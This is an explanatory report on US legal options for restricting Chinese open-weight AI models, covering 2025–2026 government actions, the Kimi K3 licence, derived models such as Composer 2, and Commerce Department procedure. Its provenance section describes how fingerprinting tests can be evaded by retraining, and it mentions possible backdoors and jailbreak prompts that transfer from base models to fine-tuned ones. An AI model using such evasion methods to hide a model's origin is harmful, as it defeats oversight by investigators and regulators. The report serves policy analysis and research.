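# Restricting Foreign-Developed Open-Weight AI Models under US Foreign-Adversary Technology Law

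## Open-weight models and the push to restrict Chinese ones

Several US laws let the government block technology from countries it regards as hostile. Officials have used them against Huawei's telecom equipment, Kaspersky's antivirus software, Chinese software in cars and the app TikTok. Since early 2025, members of Congress and officials in the Trump administration have looked for ways to impose similar restrictions on AI models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The companies publish these models as files that anyone can download, keep and change, and this difference from the earlier targets matters a good deal for the law. As of December 2026, there is no general US ban on these models.

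An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long calculation. The program converts text to numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed sequence, and predicts the next fragment of text. The sequence of operations is the model's architecture, and the numbers it multiplies by are the weights. The developer finds the weights by training, which means running enormous amounts of text through the calculation and repeatedly adjusting the weights to predict the text better. Training is the expensive part. Once it is over, the weights and the architecture together are the whole working model, and they can be stored as a set of files. Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that set off the dispute of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights, and takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight.

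An open-weight model is a model whose developer publishes its weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter it without asking the developer. People often call such models open source, though most developers keep their training data and much of their training code private, so outsiders can use the model but cannot reproduce its training. Publication is hard to undo because copies sit on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and on file-sharing networks. A company can run its copy entirely offline, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, and regulators then have little way of knowing which model it uses.

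Most people use AI through a hosted service rather than by downloading a model's weights. The model runs on someone else's servers, and the user reaches it through an app, a website or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The operator receives whatever the user types and can change or withdraw the model at any time. The same model is often available both ways, which makes the two easy to confuse. DeepSeek's phone app sends prompts to the company's servers in China, but its weights are a file of numbers that can run on a machine in Ohio without any connection to the company. American cloud companies also host Chinese open-weight models, so a customer can use one while dealing only with an American firm.

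Companies usually modify the models they download. They train them further on their own data (fine-tuning) or round the weights to fewer digits so that the models run on cheaper machines (quantization). The result is called a derived model, and it may carry an American name. Composer 2, a model in the coding tool Cursor, reportedly began as an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs (its answers) without using its weights. The new model contains none of the original weights, so comparing the two files cannot settle whether distillation took place. Both practices matter to the dispute because American companies build derived models from Chinese weights, while American officials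 accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models.

Price explains much of the demand for Chinese models. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens (word fragments) for its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half with Chinese models while using more tokens. The two House chairmen who began investigating the trend in April 2026 cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025. Because that estimate covers the whole world, it is a poor guide to how much American companies rely on these models.

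Executive Order 13873 of May 2019 defines a "foreign adversary" as a foreign government or person whose conduct, either over a long period or in serious individual cases, has done significant harm to US national security or to the safety of Americans. The Commerce Department carries out that order through its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS). When the department issued them in 2021, it named China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela as foreign adversaries. Congress used a shorter list of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in the TikTok law of 2024. The label marks the countries whose companies the government may restrict, but an actual restriction requires a further rule, order or statute.

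### From DeepSeek to a shelved blacklist

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding at a much lower price, and within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

Governments reacted to the DeepSeek app first. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek by executive action within weeks. Virginia's order barred state employees from using DeepSeek's AI on state devices, contractors from using it on state equipment, and everyone from using it over state wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would have kept other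 Chinese models off state devices as well.

In the US Senate, S. 765 would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. According to Congress Docket's summary of *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the bill covers the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service from High-Flyer. That wording fits a phone app well but is a poor fit for a downloaded weight file running inside another company's software. Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed a far broader bill in January 2025 to prohibit the import of AI technology developed in China, but it did not advance. In December 2025, Congress did pass a restriction on DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny relayed in *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove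 DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026).

Administration officials were meanwhile considering stronger steps. During 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding DeepSeek and other Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US exports. Officials also discussed a joint warning against Chinese models from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and drafted an executive order that would have made US companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. These plans stalled when others in the administration objected to the effect they would have on the market. This account comes from Axios, as reported by Tom's Hardware, and relies on unnamed sources close to the administration, so the details are uncertain.

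The effort to blacklist Chinese firms went furthest. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). The Biden administration had already listed Zhipu, a prominent Chinese lab now called Z.ai, in January 2025. American companies kept using its open-weight models because a listing restricts what US firms send to a company but not what they download from it.

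By then the administration had a new complaint. Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese firms of distilling their models on a large scale. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the accusation in a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can remove safeguards. Self-hosting addresses the earlier worry about Americans' data reaching Chinese servers fairly well, but it doesn't address a complaint about how the developer made the model.

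Six days later Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, opened their joint investigation. They wrote first to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, about Composer 2, and to Airbnb, which had said publicly it used Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service because it was "fast and cheap".

### Kimi K3 and the July statements

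Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) lists K3's early rankings as third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index, and first on Frontend Code Arena. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest proprietary models.

On 20 July Axios reported that the administration had revived the measures it shelved earlier. Officials apparently hoped mainly to get American companies to drop the models voluntarily, rather than to ban them outright. Tom's Hardware's summary of the report mentions procurement rules, the threat of Entity List designations, public pressure on companies that use Chinese models, and a campaign to highlight possible backdoors. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had both advised the White House on AI, opposed a ban. Sacks wrote that the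 leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

On 22 July, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for covert, large-scale distillation of US models. By the House committee's account, he also accused it of training on advanced systems it was not authorized to obtain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Officials said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates made it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, though his employer stands to gain if people believe that it does.

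Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as promised, before the government had announced any action against it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists the other options under discussion: an emergency declaration under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict transactions in Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and disclosure requirements. It describes the talk of export controls as puzzling, since officials wanted to limit an import. American AI companies also objected in an open letter with 179 original signatories.

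The House investigation continued in a milder tone. In a letter to DoorDash, which the House Committee on Homeland Security announced in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that companies choose Chinese open-weight models for their capability, cost and flexibility, and to avoid depending on a few proprietary suppliers. They spoke of "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive uses, whereas in April they had told Airbnb that firms adopting the models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

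### Orders, sanctions and listings since September

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a non-binding joint advisory on distillation. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

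The first order against a Chinese AI developer to cover the whole civilian government became public on 20 October. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. The order is dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) pointed out the delay in disclosing it. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before the order became public.

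Most of the department's reasons concern the hosted service: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to them, and prompts from government staff could end up there. DHS added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order goes beyond the hosted service, requiring agencies to remove third-party products built on DeepSeek wherever they run. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it also applies to federal contractors and subcontractors. It does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

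China's commerce ministry protested at once. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) dates the statement to 20 October, and Beijing Review's reprint (2026) dates it to 21 October. The ministry's spokesperson mainly criticized the order to civilian agencies as "overstretching the concept of national security", and also objected to recent American sanctions over stolen trade secrets.

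Those sanctions have little to do with open-weight models. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control published them on 19 October in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). They arise from the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of Google's AI trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the five targets as Ding's start-up, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus partnerships. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. None of the five is among the developers that the September advisory named.

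In November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that tightened restrictions on sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres abroad, as Johnson described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A week later Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Apex's listing comes closest to a new listing of a major Chinese model developer, but it concerns chips. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips but did not say that any had done so, as Bot Mutiny noted in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

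The chip rules may still affect which open-weight models Americans can download. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, may be delayed until 2027, and Moonshot could take a year or more between releases instead of six months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026).

### What is in force in December 2026

The binding rules on using Chinese models apply almost entirely to governments and those who work for them. Federal civilian agencies must keep DeepSeek out of their systems unless CISA grants an exception, the intelligence agencies have their own restriction, and several states bar it from state devices. These rules all specifically target DeepSeek, so a civilian agency that runs Kimi K3 or Qwen on its own servers breaches none of them, though its other security rules may prevent this.

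Private companies and individuals can still lawfully download, run and modify Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, and sell products built on them. They can also use the hosted services. The Commerce Department has not used its ICTS rules against an AI model, the president has not declared an IEEPA emergency over Chinese models, and Congress has not passed a statute like the TikTok law to cover them. Commerce appears not to have listed DeepSeek, despite the panel's approval, or Moonshot, despite Bessent's threat. Even if it listed them, an American company that already had the weights on its own machines could keep running them.

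## Choosing what to restrict and whether it can be enforced

An official who wanted to restrict Kimi K3 would first have to decide which act to forbid. Between Moonshot and an American user, the model may pass through a repository, a cloud company, a firm that retrains it and a product with another company's name on it. With a closed model, a single provider usually does most of this work. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* describes how open weights split it among a developer, a repository, a fine-tuning team and a product builder. In the American market, most of the parties after the developer are American companies, and a rule that binds one of them may not bind the others.

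### From the developer's servers to a private copy

The developer's own app or API is the easiest target to define, and a government order can shut down a hosted service quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The US government lacks that power over Moonshot, but it could write a rule covering the American app stores and payment companies that connect Moonshot to its customers.

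A downloaded copy of K3 cannot be disabled remotely. Hugging Face, an American company, distributes the model as 96 files, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek*. They total 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page also include a setting that lets the user's computer run program code from Moonshot's repository. Such code can do things that weights alone cannot, such as open a network connection, so a careful rule might treat the code and the weights separately.

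Few people have the hardware for a model this large, so many rent access from an American cloud company. Some companies run the model themselves. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. The two House committees accepted that hosting in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Hugging Face has run a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to analyze a security breach, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

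Beyond these uses lie derived models and mere possession, such as a researcher's copy on a disk in a drawer.

| Possible target | Does data go abroad? | What control does the developer keep? | Who would have to obey? | How could people evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | Yes, to the developer | Full control | The developer, app stores, payment and network companies | VPNs, foreign accounts, resellers |
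| Public repository | No, apart from the download request | Can delete its own page but not others' copies | Hugging Face and similar sites | Mirrors abroad, file-sharing networks, uploads under new names |
| US cloud company serving the model | Not normally; a contract could change that | None technically; some through licence or contract | The cloud company | Foreign hosts, small hosts, relabelling |
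| Firm running a downloaded copy | No, if it runs on US servers without outside connections | Licence terms only | The firm | Silence; offline use |
| Derived model under another name | Depends on who hosts it | Licence terms, if they cover derivatives | The company that sells it | Renaming, further training, deliberate disguise |
| Mere possession | No | None in practice | Every holder | Keeping the file offline |

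The right target depends on what the government is worried about. If the worry is Americans' prompts reaching Chinese servers, the app and API are nearly the whole problem, and banning copies that run in the United States would add very little. If officials want to deny Moonshot income as a penalty for distillation, they would restrict its subscriptions and its contracts with cloud companies. Flaws in the model itself are harder to address because every copy of the weights contains them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts tuned to fool a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models. An official concerned about these flaws would have to extend the rule to the bottom rows of the table, where it is hardest to enforce.

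### The Kimi K3 licence

Until K3, an American host could usually download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Earlier licences only required large services to display the model's name. The K3 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the software free of charge, but under stricter conditions that fall mainly on large companies.

One condition applies to companies that offer what Moonshot AI calls "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to the model with control over its inputs, settings or training data, as an ordinary API does. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it makes any commercial use of K3 or a derived model. Revenue from all sources counts, so almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the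 threshold, as the technology blog Interconnected points out. The definition of Model as a Service excludes companies that only relay requests to someone else's servers, and products that use the model within a particular feature.

Another condition requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show "Kimi K3" prominently in its interface. This also applies to products that use a derived model. Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to access through Moonshot's products or certified partners.

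The conditions can treat similar products differently. A travel company with no cloud business could use K3 in its customer-service assistant without asking Moonshot, though it might have to display the name. Amazon sells model access through its cloud business, so on a literal reading it would need Moonshot's agreement to use K3 in a shopping assistant.

Moonshot is in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wants up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3, according to a Reuters report covered in The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. Outlook Business reports that the parties have not settled who may see what data or how Moonshot would audit customers' token use. An audit might need only totals, but if Moonshot obtained more than that, some information about American use would again flow to China.

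The signed revenue-sharing contract helps a regulator because it looks like the sort of transaction the ICTS rules and sanctions law exist to control. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of information, but that argument is much harder to make about a signed deal. Interconnected describes this as a trade-off for Moonshot, since earning revenue also makes the company easier to regulate.

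A ban on contracts with Moonshot would reach K3 but not the Qwen models that Airbnb runs without any agreement. Large clouds would have to drop K3 or breach its licence, while a host with less than $20 million in revenue could keep serving it without contacting Moonshot. The government also could not enforce the licence itself. Only Moonshot can, and it might not want to sue an American start-up that is spreading its model during a ban.

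Contracts with hosts can bind their customers too. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models on its platform, forbids customers to remove attribution notices or to use the models or their output to build competing AI systems. Such terms at least create a list of customers who have agreed to them, which doesn't exist for people who downloaded the model files.

### Composer 2 and the problem of derived models

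After Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built Composer 2 from K2.5, a base model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor chose K2.5 after comparing base models on their knowledge of code, their ability to track a program's state, and their speed and cost in use. It continued the model's training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted many programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and its weights were adjusted according to how good the solutions were. This last stage updated all the parameters, so a number-by-number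 comparison of K2.5 and Composer 2 would probably find few exact matches.

Whether Composer 2 is a Chinese model depends on the definition. It is Chinese by ancestry, because its weights began as Moonshot's K2.5, but mostly American by computing effort. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. A rule could also look at who did the last substantial training, which was Cursor. The compute test seems the easiest to game, since a company could pass it by training for longer, and the only people who know the figures have a reason to distort them. An ancestry test avoids this problem but never expires, so a model five generations removed from K2.5 would still count as Chinese, however little of its behaviour came from Moonshot.

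The commercial links are also complicated. When Cursor's use of K2.5 became news, Moonshot said that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). A regulator could try to block the arrangement between Moonshot and Fireworks. If Cursor had instead downloaded the weights and trained on its own machines, there might have been no continuing arrangement to block, and the product would have been the same.

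The Atlantic Council raises two other awkward cases: a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, and a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. The July order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies already covers third-party products built on its models, so agencies need to know which models are in the software they buy.

Political pressure may settle Composer 2's case before any rule does. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, has told the House committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

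### Tracing where a model came from

Disclosure is the cheapest way to learn a model's origin. Companies can state it in product documentation, in government bids or, under licences like K3's, on screen in their products. This works well with large companies that have lawyers and reputations to protect, but not with anyone who has a reason to lie. In its November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Spending records are less useful for tracing models than for tracing telecom equipment because the weights are free to download.

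A file hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so Hugging Face or a cloud company could quickly find and remove exact copies of K3 on its own systems. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and rounding or fine-tuning changes nearly all of the weights, so hashes can't identify models derived from K3.

For these, researchers have developed tests that look for inherited traits, often called fingerprints. Some compare the weights of two models directly. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, start from the fact that most language models consist of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through. They multiply together the matrices that produce the correction, which gives one square matrix M for each block, and split it in two:

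M = (tr(M)/d) · I + E

Here I is the identity matrix, d is its width and tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. Training gives every model of this type a large identity component, so that component is not evidence of ancestry. The remainder, E, differs between separately trained models but persists through later editing. Thakur and Khoury match the blocks of the two models, measure how closely the E matrices point in the same direction, and average the results. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. They classify a suspect model as related if it scores higher than every independently trained model in a comparison group.

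The test perfectly distinguished related models from unrelated ones in two sets of small models, with up to about 30 million parameters. In a further test on descendants of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, two lightly modified versions scored above 0.99, while seven independently trained models scored below 0.001. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 at length on more code, scored 0.336. CodeLlama is the closest parallel to Composer 2, and its score suggests that heavy retraining weakens the signal considerably without erasing it. However, Composer 2's base is about 150 times larger than any model in that comparison.

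Simple disguises do not defeat the test. Shuffling a model's internal units without changing its answers ruins a plain comparison of weights but does not affect this score. On the small models, an attacker who retrained specifically to lower the score reached the detection threshold with only a 1.5 percent loss in performance, though getting reliably below it took a 12 percent loss. The test also requires the weights of both models, which must match in depth and width, so an agency would need Cursor's cooperation or a legal order to use it on Composer 2. Nor can the test show which model was derived from the other. If a Chinese lab had fine-tuned an American model, the American original would be flagged as a relative. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* is an example of research on determining the direction of descent.

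Other tests need only the suspect model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses the fact that models derived from another model often inherit its unusual mistakes. The method searches 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam-style benchmark and picks 40 that the original model confidently gets wrong, with the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, and where an unrelated model seldom makes the same error. It then puts those 40 questions to the suspect and counts the matching mistakes. Choosing the questions takes about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect takes 38 seconds. The method also needs the original model's internal probabilities, which anyone can obtain when the weights are public.

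Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair 96.7 percent of the time. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs, the method caught 87.8 percent of related ones. Most products an agency screened would not derive from a banned model, so even a low error rate could produce many false accusations. If an agency tested 1,000 products, of which 50 derived from a banned model, it would catch about 44 of them at those rates and wrongly flag nine or ten others, making nearly one accusation in five false. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the sole basis for enforcement. They did not test the method against a company trying to hide a model's origin, and they note that an attacker could retrain a model to answer differently on questions from the public benchmark, though a private question set would make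 that harder.

Stronger statistical evidence is possible if the original developer helps. Language models remember text seen late in training slightly better than text seen early. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to check whether a suspect model predicts the original's training examples better the later they appeared in the original's training. If the developer shuffled its data, an independent model can show this pattern only by chance, with a probability the researchers can calculate. They tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, and in all but six cases that probability was around one in a hundred million or less. The test needs the order of the training data, so Moonshot could use it to prove that someone had copied K3, but an American agency could not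 do so without Moonshot's records.

How well these methods would withstand serious evasion is still disputed. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a dishonest host and completely defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) presents a newer method that did better against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. On a 7-billion-parameter model, stronger evasion attempts barely lowered the similarity score further and badly damaged the model. This is encouraging for investigators, but an evader can choose which test to prepare for and can accept a small loss of quality.

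The researchers also disagree about whether a distilled model counts as a relative of the model it was distilled from. Thakur and Khoury treat the two as unrelated, and distilled models score about 0.002 on their test. Zhang and colleagues include distilled models among the relatives their method should find. A rule against "derived" models would have to define whether the term covers distilled models before any laboratory could test for them.

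### What a ban could stop

A ban would work best on companies that sell access openly. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Databricks can't serve K3 in secret, and they would not risk their other business for it. Hugging Face could take down the official files and search for exact copies. An essay in Tech Policy Press supports banning dangerous open-weight models from any country. It argues that even determined users could not easily get the weights under a ban, because they would need a platform like Hugging Face or a big cloud company, and a US ban can reach both.

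The argument has some merit for the largest models. Someone who obtains K3 from a foreign mirror still needs machines with well over a terabyte of fast memory, and most people would have to rent them. The argument is much weaker for small models, including cut-down versions of large ones, which can run on a laptop. Even for K3, it doesn't account for companies and universities that already own suitable hardware and could have downloaded the weights at any time since 27 July.

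Ordinary firms would mostly comply, given time. According to IANS, DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each, and estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. A ban would need a long transition to avoid breaking working products, and the supposed danger would remain during that time.

An American order could not recall copies already in private hands or, as Notebookcheck notes, bind users or hosts in other countries. India's Sarvam has already begun selling Chinese models, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). An American developer who lost access through a US cloud could send the same prompts to a host in another country, and some would. A ban meant to keep data safe would then move those users' data from an American server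 to a foreign one, perhaps Moonshot's own.

Inside the United States, inspectors looking for offline copies would depend on whistleblowers, audits, lawsuits between companies and accidental disclosures like the one that exposed Composer 2. A ban on possession would also cover a copy stored on a researcher's disk, but it would give inspectors no better way to find it. The people most likely to ignore such a ban are those who want the model for criminal purposes.

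The government's task would get somewhat easier over time. A downloaded copy does not improve by itself, and at the present pace of development a model near the frontier in July looks ordinary a year later. A firm that secretly kept using K3 would fall behind competitors with newer models unless it also obtained Moonshot's later releases, breaking the rule again each time.

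## Using the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department's rules for foreign technology entering the United States rest on Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed on 15 May 2019. The order declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology, and gave the Secretary of Commerce the president's IEEPA powers to deal with it. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year. The order's Federal Register entry (2019) refers to a presidential notice of 11 May 2026, presumably the latest renewal.

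The order covers any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of this technology, provided a foreign country or national has some interest in the property. A transaction becomes illegal only after the secretary makes two findings. The first is that the technology comes from someone under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. The second is that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage to such technology in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

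Commerce took years to settle how to use this power. President Trump issued separate orders against TikTok and WeChat in August 2020 and against eight other Chinese apps in January 2021. President Biden withdrew them in June 2021 and instead gave Commerce criteria for judging internet-connected apps, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Rescinds TikTok and WeChat Prohibitions* explained. Interim rules took effect that year. Commerce published the final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, in the Federal Register on 6 December 2024. It took effect on 4 February 2025 and is codified at 15 CFR Part 791. The rule added no restrictions of its own, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) noted, and mainly settled how Commerce runs a case.

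### How a case proceeds

Commerce can open a review on its own initiative, on a referral from another agency, or after a private company volunteers information. Companies that commented on the draft feared that rivals would abuse this last route. Commerce replied that it would vet what it received and could punish false statements. The fear would be reasonable in a case against Moonshot, since much of the distillation evidence would come from American labs that compete with it.

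Commerce first checks whether a transaction falls within the rules. The transaction must involve a person or property under US jurisdiction and a foreign interest in the property, and must have begun, been pending or ended on or after 19 January 2021. The technology must also be integral to something on a list that explicitly names AI and includes networks, cloud hosting, internet-connected apps, critical infrastructure and emerging technologies. For some categories, the interim rules required a million users or units sold, but Commerce dropped that minimum in 2024, reasoning that a product with few users can still be dangerous if those users have access to government secrets.

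Commerce then checks whether the rules cover the supplier. A headquarters in China is enough, so Alibaba is covered even though its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. In weighing the risk, the secretary may consider the product's technical capabilities and market share, the developer's ties to an adversary's military or intelligence services, the likelihood and severity of harm, and whether measures short of a ban would address the risk. For internet-connected apps, the secretary may also consider factors such as the sensitivity of the data they collect and whether outsiders audit them.

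| Step | Who must act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce circulates its assessment | Other agencies comment | 21 days |
| Commerce circulates a proposed Initial Determination | Other agencies receive notice | At least 21 days |
| Commerce serves the Initial Determination | The company replies, in up to 50 pages | 30 days, plus up to 30 more for good cause |
| Commerce circulates a proposed Final Determination | Other agencies agree or object | 14 days; silence counts as agreement |
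| Commerce issues the Final Determination | The secretary | 180 days from service of the Initial Determination, extendable at the secretary's discretion |

The Initial Determination must give the factual basis for the proposed ban or conditions, but it cannot refer to classified information, and the company has no right to see the government's file. The company may dispute the facts, argue that circumstances have changed, or offer "mitigation", meaning changes to the product or business that reduce the risk. The secretary then prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it on agreed conditions, and there is no appeal inside the department. In 2024 Commerce removed the interim rules' mention of the least restrictive means of dealing with the risk, and the secretary now decides what means are necessary.

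If the two agency periods run one after the other and Commerce uses its full 180 days, a case takes about seven months from the first assessment. Moonshot has been releasing a new model roughly every six months, so an order confined to K3 could arrive after K3's successor. But if the company does not answer within 30 days, the secretary may skip the last round of consultation and issue the Final Determination about ten weeks after the assessment. When the users are too numerous to identify, Commerce needs to serve only the supplier. In a case about open weights, Moonshot might see no point in answering, and the American companies running its model, which have the most at stake, might first hear of the case from the published prohibition.

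### Kaspersky and connected vehicles

A case of this kind normally ends in an order about one supplier. Commerce wrote in 2024 that every review so far had covered all the technology of a single company, because that company was the source of the risk. Its first prohibition under these rules was the Final Determination against Kaspersky, the Russian maker of antivirus software, announced on 20 June 2024. From 20 July, Kaspersky could make no new agreements with US customers for the products the order covered. From 29 September, it could no longer send US machines code updates or the signature files used to recognize new malware, or run its cloud network on those machines. Reselling its software and building it into other companies' products also had to end by then. Commerce exempted some threat-intelligence, training and consulting services, and told existing users that they would face no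 penalty for keeping the software.

Commerce's ban on Kaspersky antivirus software worked mainly by cutting off updates. Such software soon becomes useless without updates to detect new malware, so Commerce could end its use without pursuing individual households. The updates were also a large part of the danger, because they let a company under Russian jurisdiction put new code on American computers. A downloaded copy of Qwen receives nothing from Alibaba, so it would work just as well after a similar order.

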